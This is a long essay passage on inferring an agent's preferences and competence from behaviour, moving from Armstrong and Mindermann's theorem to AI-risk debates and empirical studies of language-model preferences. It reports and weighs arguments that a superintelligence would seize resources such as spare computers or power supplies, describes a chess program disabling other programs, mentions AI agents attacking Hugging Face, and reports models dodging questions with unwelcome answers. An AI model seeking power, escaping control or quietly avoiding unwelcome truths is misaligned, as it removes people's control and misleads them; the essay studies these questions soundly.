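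Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable description is much longer than the pairs in the table. It would have to include how far Ruth falls short of rationality in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pairs in the table need no such details, because in each of them Ruth either never makes a mistake or makes the same one at every step. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so a description that includes them has to specify whose judgement it follows.

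One critic replied that Ruth's behaviour is complicated too, so a long description of her could still be the shortest way to produce it. The shortest program might first compute what she wants and then how she goes about getting it. The pairs in the table would have to contain that program and would be slightly longer. Armstrong compared the two descriptions to compressed files. A file that unpacks into Ruth's behaviour plus a detailed record of her biases should be longer than one that unpacks into the behaviour alone, unless there is a simple way to compute the biases from the behaviour. He accepted that such a way might exist, but took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it. The conjecture remains open, and the argument about Ruth's twin doesn't depend on it.

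Penalizing long running times doesn't solve the problem either, because a planner that ignores preferences takes about as long to run as Ruth's policy itself. Requiring the planner and the preferences to be about equally complicated would exclude the three pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that similar pairs would remain. For example, a new pair could use the first pair in half of all situations and the second pair in the rest.

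### Competence comes first

Yudkowsky infers a mind's preferences before its power, but inferring the preferences already requires an assumption about power. When the caretaker concluded that her visitor liked the jars in order, she assumed that it tended to get what it wanted. If it always got the opposite of what it wanted, it liked perfect order least, and a morning of perfect order showed 0 bits of power instead of 4.6.

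Under the exponential rule, an agent's choices depend only on its power λ multiplied by the difference in utility between its options. Suppose Ruth spends about seven times as often as she saves. She may have a λ of 1 and value spending 2 units more than saving, a λ of 2 and value spending 1 unit more, or a λ of −1 and value saving 2 units more. All three cases give the same choice probabilities, so an observer has to assume something about Ruth's competence before inferring what she wants from her choices. Dennett makes one such assumption when he starts from perfect rationality.

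Researchers who infer preferences from data usually make this assumption openly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that infer preferences from people's choices over time. Both fields assume that people maximise an expected reward, and both explain why people's choices look partly random by adding shocks that the observer can't see.

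The assumption may make no difference to forecasting. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem with a choice between two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data could change their relative probability, and a physicist could use either. Similarly, the caretaker's predictions would be just as good if her visitor secretly hated order. But Ruth and her twin would want opposite things from a bank, so the bank can't treat the two descriptions as interchangeable.

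### Looking inside

The commenter Veedrac accepted that simplicity can't distinguish a planner and its preferences from their negatives, but thought that this left out the physical person. Someone who competently pursues a good outcome might be physically different from someone who incompetently pursues a bad one, and one of them might be simpler. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, answered that having certain preferences is an interpretation an observer chooses for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's purpose is prediction, while Armstrong wants to learn people's preferences in order to satisfy them, and he argues that the best interpretation for one purpose need not be the best for the other.

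In the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Veedrac drew an analogy to temperature. One could assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder things, and neither scale is much simpler, but some things are still hotter than others. Veedrac also said that anyone who denied that he preferred a happy life to a life of agony would be wrong about the world. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in people, but he thought it was enough that people could find them in themselves and one another.

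Armstrong's denial is stronger than his theorem supports. The theorem covers only what an observer can learn from behaviour and simplicity, and a brain contains more evidence. If Ruth's twin had one mechanism that ranked outcomes and another that reliably chose the lowest-ranked, the two faults would have to cancel out in every situation, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If her brain has no such separate parts, the twin seems to differ from Ruth only in how someone describes her. Either way, the imaginary twin seems a less serious alternative.

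An appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann shows how looking inside a mind could help identify its preferences. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely holding could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as if he has it, and she stays in. She may want Bob's money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. If she were a computer program, an observer might be able to tell which by looking at how it works. In the first case it would estimate her chances from the cards and stay in when they are good, while in the second it would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and stay in when they are bad.

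But the observer has to know what the parts of the program mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and a brain has no labels. Someone who found the part of Ruth's brain that becomes active when she sees a coat would still have to decide whether it represented what she wanted or what misled her.

### What people already share

Most people would dismiss Ruth's twin without looking at a brain. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they didn't learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong attributes the shared assumptions to an evolved capacity for empathy. Using empathy feels simple to people, but a mind without it would need a long description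 to get the same results.

These assumptions are good enough for many purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, without needing to rule out the possibility that drivers were trying to get lost. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which labelling a few examples of human bias would supply most of what an observer needs to add.

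They are less decisive in Ruth's case. Her mother may think she is weak-willed, while a friend may think she is young and sensibly enjoying her money. Both rely on the same human capacity for empathy, and both would reject the twin. The caretaker also can't assume that her own empathy would work on an unknown visitor.

### A locked account and a game

An observer can learn more about Ruth by changing her circumstances. In a 2006 study, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some customers an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Although the account was more restrictive than an ordinary one, 28% accepted. After a year, average savings had grown 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in a comparison group. If Ruth asked for such an account, the most natural explanation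 would be that she wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. If she simply preferred spending, an observer would expect her to refuse it.

Observing an agent in varied circumstances helps much more if the observer already assumes it is rational. Rawat and Rust report that two sufficiently different environments can then be enough to identify its rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect its choices. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains in any number of environments, because a planner that ignores preferences can copy what Ruth does in all of them. Someone determined to call her rational could say that she likes both spending and locked accounts.

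Another way to narrow the choice is to measure a person's mistakes on tasks where her goal is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that use tasks with known rewards to estimate how randomly people choose or what they wrongly believe about their surroundings. One study used the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable to estimate people's skill at a driving task.

Suppose Ruth plays a game for prize money and chooses the better of two options 73% of the time when it is worth 1 unit more. By the exponential rule, her λ is about 1. If she spends in 88% of sales, spending must be worth about 2 units more to her than saving. If she had chosen the better option in the game only 27% of the time, her λ would be about −1, and the same behaviour in sales would mean she valued saving more.

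The game can distinguish Ruth from her twin only if the experimenter assumes that she wants the prize and that she makes the same kinds of mistake with her own money as she does in the game. Neither assumption follows from anything Ruth does, so the theorem still holds to that extent. But both are much easier to accept than a direct guess about whether she really wants to save, and once the experimenter accepts them, the rest of Ruth's behaviour becomes evidence about what she wants.

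## An imagined superintelligence: the method in arguments about AI risk

In September 2013, LessWrong users debated whether a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would do what we want because it understood what we want. A bank that wanted to help Ruth would first have to work out what she wants, but the imagined machine has already worked out what we want.

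### A genie that understands

The post that started the debate imagines someone who summons a superintelligence and wishes for his values to be fulfilled. The result is a disaster, and he considers three explanations. The machine may have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to grant the wish, but then it wasn't a superintelligence. Or it may have hated him, but then someone must have built it to hate him. He concludes that the disaster could never happen, and that making an AI safe only requires telling it to be friendly. According to the post, he has overlooked the possibility that the machine understood the wish and didn't care about it.

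Among humans, a confidence trickster may know what his victim wants better than her friends do and use that knowledge to take her savings. In the terms of the caretaker's method, understanding a wish increases an agent's power without changing its preferences.

According to the post, a machine that cares what people mean would solve the problem but would not be easy to build. The post assumes that programmers would write a simpler program, called a *seed*, which would improve itself until it was superintelligent. The finished machine could tell the programmers exactly what they should have written, but it would already have the preferences they did write and no reason to change them. They could tell the seed to adopt better values once it was clever enough to understand them, but they would have to express "better values" as criteria the seed could apply, and any mistake in those criteria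 would carry over to the finished machine.

This shows that understanding a wish doesn't guarantee caring about it, but not that any particular AI would fail to care. The post also assumes that people write an AI's goals in code. Today's developers instead train language models on examples and feedback, so a future system's preferences may depend on what training produces.

### Paperclips on alternate days

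The participant who brought the intentional stance into the debate used it to explain what "caring" means for a machine: an AI cares about whatever it steers the world toward, regardless of any inner experience. Someone asked why it should then matter whether the AI has a model of its surroundings. The participant replied that the definition doesn't require a model, but that a system without one couldn't bring about improbable results in many different environments.

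The participant's example is an AI that makes paperclips on some days of the week and destroys them on others. The participant thought an observer should say that this AI has crazy preferences, rather than imagine a sane mind that wants paperclips and is struggling against faulty programming. We distinguish what Ruth does from what her ideal self would want because we care about her conscious desires. The participant argued that with an AI that isn't a person, we care only about what it does to its surroundings, so we generally assume that it is rational.

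The two descriptions can still lead to different forecasts. Suppose the AI makes paperclips from Monday to Friday and melts them down at the weekend. If it wanted paperclips but couldn't stop itself from melting them, it would have a reason to hide its stock on Friday night, much as Ruth might ask for a locked savings account. If it wanted the whole weekly cycle, it would leave the paperclips where they were and might order a bigger furnace. An observer who saw it hiding paperclips would have to add an exception to the description of its strange preference, and it might then be shorter to describe the AI as struggling to control itself. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that an AI has strange preferences, but further evidence could overturn that assumption.

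### Wanting as steering

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They use "want" much as the participant used "care". According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page on the book's website, saying that an AI wants something means that it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. The AI may or may not have feelings like ours.

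Another page, *The Road to Wanting*, treats wanting as a matter of degree. A rock that rolls down a mountain doesn't want to reach the bottom, but a rock that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in high ravines would behave as if it wanted to. A thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F shows a very simple form of wanting. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely.

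In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that dragged a cricket to her burrow, went inside to inspect it, and came out to fetch the cricket. If he moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He got her to do this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the second wasp seems more purposeful because she found a way round the problem, although they allow that she may only have had slightly more flexible reflexes.

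Yudkowsky's 2008 conditions were stricter. Under them, an engineer has no reason to say that a thermostat wants anything, because she can describe it more plainly without mentioning goals. The newer definition depends on how many kinds of obstacle a system can overcome, whatever the observer knows about its mechanism. This suits an argument about danger, because a missile will turn toward its target even if an engineer can describe its guidance system circuit by circuit.

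The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected to this way of talking in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He argued that a computer follows simple instructions, and that our inability to understand a complicated program isn't evidence that it has desires. He attributed an AI's apparent pursuit of goals to its training. Treating such systems as agents, he concluded, "substitutes metaphor for mechanism", and he worried more about people misusing or wrongly trusting AI.

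One of Fortnow's readers replied by invoking Dennett's stances. Fortnow had cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can work out from a program's code what its output will be like. The reader took this to make predicting language models from their mechanism more or less infeasible, and so as a reason to try the intentional stance on them. On the behavioural definition, Fortnow's explanation is also compatible with the claim he rejects, since training could make a system steer. But goal-seeking that comes from training may not extend to situations unlike those in training, and the argument for extinction depends on such situations.

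Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that people fear a machine that wants things more than one that knows things, and raises the question of whether machines can want anything. If wanting means steering toward an outcome, an observer can test for it by putting obstacles in the machine's way and seeing what happens, though observation may never settle whether the machine has feelings.

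### Predicting the end without the route

Just as Yudkowsky expected to reach the airport without being able to predict the turns, an observer who knew what a superintelligence preferred could expect it to get its way without knowing how. Anyone who hoped to stop it would be like Mr. G, who should expect to lose to Kasparov even though he can't predict the winning moves. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) cautiously states that AI systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than people at attaining them, so the risk to us is serious to the extent that their goals might conflict with ours.

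The observer could also predict some intermediate aims without knowing the final one, just as she could recognise good gears in a machine of unknown purpose. Electricity, computing power and raw materials are useful for almost any large project. Suppose she considers twenty final goals equally likely, and more computing power would help with eighteen of them. Suppose also that a system takes over some spare computers 95% of the time if they would help with its goal, and 5% of the time if they wouldn't. She can then predict with 86% confidence that the system will take the computers, although she gives each final goal only a 5% chance. Seeing it take them would teach her little about its final goal, because the probability of each of the eighteen would rise only to about 5.5%.

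Gathering information is another likely intermediate aim. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also on the book's website, argues that an AI could investigate its surroundings whenever it expected the information to be useful, without enjoying discovery. An observer who watched it run experiments would therefore be wrong to infer that it valued knowledge for its own sake, and shouldn't expect it to keep scientists alive out of a sense of kinship.

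Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave a mathematical version of the argument about resources. In their toy universe, an agent doesn't care what happens in the region where the humans live, but can use the resources there to get more of what it wants elsewhere. They proved that if extra resources allow a strictly better result, every optimal plan uses them. The humans therefore lose their resources even though the agent isn't hostile to them. Soares made the same point about the real world on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect.

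The theorem doesn't cover an agent that wouldn't benefit from extra resources. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* averages over many possible goals and treats such agents as rare. But an AI's goals won't be drawn at random from a set that a mathematician has defined. If most of the goals that training could produce included leaving people in control, the observer's twenty goals would not be representative of them.

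### What the argument has to bring with it

The caretaker inferred her visitor's preferences from what it did to the jars. Nobody has observed a superintelligence acting, so the method can't be used to infer its preferences. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would cause human extinction has to assume, on other grounds, that it will have stable preferences about the wider world and that these will conflict with ours.

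In a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares gave a reason to expect far-reaching preferences. AI systems at the time were poor at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or writing a book series with a lot of foreshadowing, and they showed little sign of wanting things. He argued that these were more or less the same fact, because a long project keeps running into unexpected obstacles, and a system that overcomes them all is already behaving as if it wants the result.

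A commenter doubted that this follows. A system that is good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" may answer the same question about Y equally well, without wanting X or Y. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point with Google Maps, which finds good routes without trying to acquire anything. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only inside a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a general intelligence would have to build its own. She also thought it made little difference whether an AI carries out its plans or only writes them, because people who follow a plan they can't understand become an extension of the AI.

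Stable preferences also have to belong to something. In a discussion of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader complained that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to treat a superintelligence as a single thing with a fixed purpose and need to justify this. Another pointed out that two copies of the chess program Stockfish will play against each other rather than cooperate, even though they are identical. A third compared most minds to scrap iron, which could be strongly magnetic but usually isn't. An observer predicting what a million copies of an AI will do would have to decide whether to attribute a single preference ordering to the whole group or a separate one to each copy, and the two choices could lead to very different forecasts.

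Soares uses the history of our species to explain why an AI's preferences would differ from ours. Aliens who watched early humans might have said that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control made it clear that humans had wanted other things, such as good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to lead to descendants. Soares thinks that training, like evolution, could select for one result and produce an AI that wants others.

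Critics answer that AI should pick up human values because developers train it on human writing. The book's website replies that this helps, but not enough. It draws an analogy with a million monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but still have practically no chance of doing so. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that flourishing people are rarely the most efficient solution to a problem, so a superintelligence would have to care about people specifically to keep them flourishing.

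The monkey analogy makes the conclusion look more certain than it is, because the monkeys type at random and nobody corrects them. Training repeatedly adjusts a system toward the behaviour its developers want. It may still miss, as evolution did, but the chance of missing depends on how training works, and nobody can estimate it by counting possible texts or goals.

Reviewers criticized the same gap. The reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes complained that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things, but later acknowledged that an experiment reported by Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no empirical evidence where a reader would expect it. Their objection is fair by the method's own standard, since the caretaker accepted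 her visitor only after it had passed a test she set in advance.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Some writers hoped to derive a superintelligence's goals from mathematics. Suppose someone with an apple would pay a penny to exchange it for a cherry, another to exchange the cherry for a banana, and another to exchange the banana for the apple. A trader could make all three exchanges with her and leave her with the same apple and three pennies fewer. *Coherence arguments* conclude from such cases that an agent should have consistent preferences and, when outcomes are uncertain, choose the action with the highest average utility. A superintelligence wouldn't let anyone exploit it this way, so we should expect it to maximise some utility function, which sounds dangerous if the function is the wrong one.

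Shah thought the last step didn't follow. For any system, one can define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the system does what it was going to do anyway and 0 points otherwise, and the system will maximise that function perfectly. His example is a robot that twitches at random, which has a utility function in this sense but won't try to acquire a power station. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

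Yudkowsky had already excluded the robot's utility function by requiring a goal to shorten the description of what a system does. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 random moves, each chosen from four options. Listing the moves takes 2,000 bits. Shah's utility function has to contain the same list, so stating it takes at least 2,000 bits. Now suppose another robot makes 1,000 moves while collecting coffee cups around an office. If stating that goal takes 50 bits and each move then takes 0.3 bits to specify, the total is 350 bits, a saving of 1,650. MacDermott and colleagues likewise measure the extent to which a system can be seen as optimising a goal, which differs between the two robots.

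The compression condition answers the objection that calling something a maximiser is empty. It doesn't restore the argument from coherence, because it leaves open whether a superintelligence would resemble the coffee robot or the twitching one. Shah thought that people were likely to build goal-directed systems, and that a system with an explicitly written utility function would probably be goal-directed, since such a function has to be fairly simple. But he argued that these are claims about what people will build, which no theorem about consistent preferences can establish.

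Grace argues that coherence still pushes systems toward goals. If a system cares about some outcomes and notices that its inconsistency is keeping it from achieving them, it has a reason to become more consistent. This reason applies only to a system that already cares about outcomes.

A later defender of the coherence argument replied to Shah that training would eliminate the strange preferences he relies on. A system rewarded for results loses reward by running in circles, so developers don't end up with one that loves doing so. He cited the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in 2026 as an example of what such training produces. Another commenter accepted the point about training but thought it confirmed Shah's. The argument for danger has to explain why an AI will care about outcomes, and then show what a very capable AI that cares about outcomes will do. Training on results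 may explain the first part, but it is evidence about how developers work, and coherence contributes only to the second part.

### Situations nobody has seen

Shah raised a different objection in the comments on an essay that recommended Dennett's approach to AI safety researchers. The essay proposed that a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. Shah largely agreed but pointed out that arguments about AI risk concern behaviour in circumstances that have never occurred. An observer may have predicted an AI well for years by treating it as rational, but Shah asked why the same method should still work in a new situation where it predicts human extinction.

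An observer might suppose that a chess program wants to win by making good moves, or that it wants to win by any means, including tampering with its opponent's computer. If the program can only submit legal moves, both suppositions make the same predictions, so even ten thousand games won't change the odds between them. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that training has no mechanism to produce the second kind of program, because any part of the network devoted to the outside world is wasted when the task is chess. A reader replied that the worry is about systems trained on a much wider range of tasks.

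Training a program only to play a game might still lead it to affect things outside the game. One commenter imagined a chess program whose search fills the computer's memory, so that the operating system shuts down other programs to free some. The chess program can then search further and wins more often, so training reinforces filling the memory, even though the program has no information about other programs. The commenter compared this thought experiment to an evolved tic-tac-toe program that won by making the board so large that its opponents crashed. An observer who assumed that the chess program wanted to play well would have had no reason to expect it to disable anything.

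One reply to Shah was that an observer can require her account of a system's goals to hold in new situations as well as familiar ones. To have any confidence that it will, she needs further assumptions about how the system works inside and what kinds of goals its training tends to produce. Relying on such assumptions means conceding most of Shah's point that a case for AI risk needs something beyond the stance, such as details of the mechanism or trends in the behaviour of real systems.

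The example of the aliens who watched early humans shows how much depends on these additions. The aliens attributed to humans a simple goal that predicted nearly everything they saw, but the prediction failed once humans could have sex without having children. The example supports Soares's expectation of strange goals, but it is also a reason for caution in forecasting what an AI will do with great power. The aliens might have avoided the mistake by giving the humans something sweet with no nutritional value. An observer can similarly use small-scale tests to distinguish between an AI's possible goals. But she can't count on repeating the most important test, in which the AI is able to overpower everyone, because she may not get another chance if she wrongly predicts that it will behave well.

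### Whether there is a fact about agents

The same essay claimed that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. It advised asking how well someone with our information could predict future AI systems by treating them as agents, instead of asking whether they will "be" agents. It applied the same view to people, claiming that a person's sense of having beliefs and desires comes from one part of the mind taking the intentional stance toward the rest.

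Some readers objected that the claim is less striking than it sounds, because whether something is a tree or a chair also depends on how people define those words. One reader thought behaviour was only part of what people mean by agency. If someone moves a metal ball with a hidden magnet, the ball may look purposeful, but it has no goals of its own and can't compare possible actions. An observer who found the magnet would attribute the purpose to whoever was holding it. Another reader welcomed the claim, especially as applied to people, but asked how anyone should respond to a threat from AI if agency depends on the observer.

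The last question is less troubling if how well the stance predicts a system's behavior is an objective fact, which was Dennett's view and the one taken in the essay. If a system keeps finding new ways to stay connected to a power supply, a Martian might describe this without mentioning goals, but the city's lights would go out at the same moment whether or not the description mentioned them.

Dennett worried about AI for other reasons. In 2015 he wrote that the real danger was people giving clueless machines authority far beyond their competence. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a May 2023 essay in The Atlantic, he warned about programs that can pass for human beings online. He called them the most dangerous artifacts in human history and thought they could destroy human freedom. He argued that people can hardly avoid taking the intentional stance toward anything that talks sensibly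 to them, and that whoever controls such a program can exploit the trust that follows. He wanted the law to require a mark on everything these programs produce, like the banknote patterns that prevent photocopying, with severe penalties for anyone who removed it.

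## Language models: inferring goals and abilities from behaviour

A language model is a program that developers train to continue text and then usually train further to answer as a helpful assistant. An observer can give a model thousands of choices in an afternoon, change its circumstances at will, and sometimes inspect its internal workings. The caretaker had none of these advantages. Even so, researchers disagree about what current models want, how capable they are, and whether it makes sense to ask.

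### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

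A model's answers to the same question often vary, so they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies too, following a bell curve around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ and σ² are the average and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

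This formula has to account for choices between all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes with 1,000 numbers. If it also predicts choices left out of the fit, it is a far shorter description than a list of answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that it predicted such choices more accurately for larger models. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

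Next they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore predict some answers outside the "A" or "B" format, though the questions are still about what the model would choose.

The method can also find preferences that a model doesn't report. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first is worth about ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly.

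### Wording and order

Answers like these might depend on how someone asks the question. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and replaced the option labels "A" and "B" with others. GPT-4o's rankings of the outcomes stayed much the same. But two rankings of hundreds of outcomes can correlate strongly and still order many pairs of similarly valued outcomes differently.

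The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that as an answer. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and utilities fitted to the averages predicted other choices much better.

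The improvement is a good reason to average, but it doesn't prove that the models were indifferent. A model that slightly prefers the parrot but has a stronger habit of answering "A" would also answer "A" both times, and averaging would hide its preference.

### One ordering or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ordering plus random noise could explain the remaining inconsistencies. Seven models compared jokes by funniness, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people by which of them a runaway car should sacrifice. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If it has one ordering and every item is equally noisy, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than chance could explain,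 even with the wording and order held fixed.

The rule doesn't apply to Mazeika's formula, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose A averages 2 and B averages 1, with almost no variation, while C averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The formula then predicts that the model will choose A over B nearly every time, but A over C only 58% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika's formula can't produce this cycle, whatever the averages and variances.

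A group of voters can produce a cycle even when each voter is consistent. If a third rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted up to five orderings to each model, each used with some probability. In most cases this predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, and the gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

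Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, needed one ordering for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to need nearly five for the dilemmas. However, when Chawla and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data, it became less reliable at five orderings.

A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, it placed Denver, which ranks 19th, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. An observer can check those rankings against the right answer and see that the model is confused. No such check exists for whom a car should sacrifice, so a confused model and one with conflicting values could give the same answers. Chawla and colleagues add that errors shared by several items could also look like multiple orderings.

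### Saying, choosing and doing

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the preferences that models state in general terms with those they reveal in concrete scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the result depends heavily on which answers the experimenter allows. When models could give a neutral answer to the general questions, their stated preferences matched their forced choices in the scenarios much better, because this excluded weak preferences. When they could give a neutral answer in the scenarios, many models always answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between stated and revealed preferences fell to about zero or below.

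Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that a choice in a hypothetical scenario reveals little, because the model faces no consequences. They therefore had each of 20 models start work on the task it chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a task and a version twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

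In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and Wang and colleagues used the choices to give each question an Elo rating, as in chess. Questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions, so a model would choose the alternative about 86% of the time. A model that never flatters anyone could still avoid giving unwelcome answers by choosing other questions, and an observer who read only its answers would miss this.

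Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models chose in cycles less often. Part of this trend may come from weaker models that habitually pick the first or the second option. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong habits of this kind, the trend on a set of professional tasks was no longer distinguishable from chance.

They suggest that many of these preferences did not come from deliberate training, since developers have no obvious reason to make a model dislike tedious work. But they couldn't check this, because they had no access to the models from before the later stages of training. It is also uncertain whether a longer list of Roman numerals is any worse for a model than a shorter one. If it isn't, a model has little reason to choose differently when it must do the chosen task than when the choice is hypothetical.

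A model's preferences could affect how well it works as well as what it chooses. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model ranked high, and the other used one it ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

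| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first produced the better work |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model prefers | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea to make an effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they could clearly do better. Their work got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, which suggests they took some notice of what the sponsor would fund. But offering them something they had ranked highly made no reliable difference to their work.

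The utilities may describe only how a model answers questions about outcomes. Alternatively, the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, but their response to harmful outcomes would then need a separate explanation, such as that they learned in training to avoid them. In either case, a utility function can predict a model's choices very accurately and still be nearly useless for predicting its effort.

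### Preferences and mistakes together

So far the observer has inferred a model's preferences but not how well the model acts on them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both at once. Its utility function covers an agent's own payoff, the payoffs of others, inequality and the environment. Other parameters describe how the agent may decide imperfectly, by discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating its last action or acting at random.

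Suppose an agent takes one coin now instead of leaving it in a common fund that would pay the agent three coins next round. The agent may discount the future steeply, as Ruth may have done when she emptied her savings account. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the agent cared little for money from the fund, or disliked what the fund did for others.

Abels and colleagues had language models play three games that set private gain against a shared benefit. They assigned the models 24 sets of priorities and also gave them 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences. The preferences measured by these tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but parameters fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Predictions of new choices were more accurate when they allowed for mistakes than when they assumed optimal planning.

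Predicting play in a second game is good evidence that the parameters capture something lasting about the model, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. Abels and colleagues can separate preferences from mistakes only because they allow for just a few kinds of mistake, which don't include reliably doing the opposite of what the agent wants.

### Ability and effort

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to tell these apart, much as the babysitter did with the toy on the floor. They define *goal-directedness* as how far a model uses its abilities and resources to reach a given goal:

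goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

The tasks take place in a simulated world of toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error, typically 10%. For a 10-centimetre block, that is a centimetre, but averaging 25 measurements reduces the typical error to 2 millimetres.

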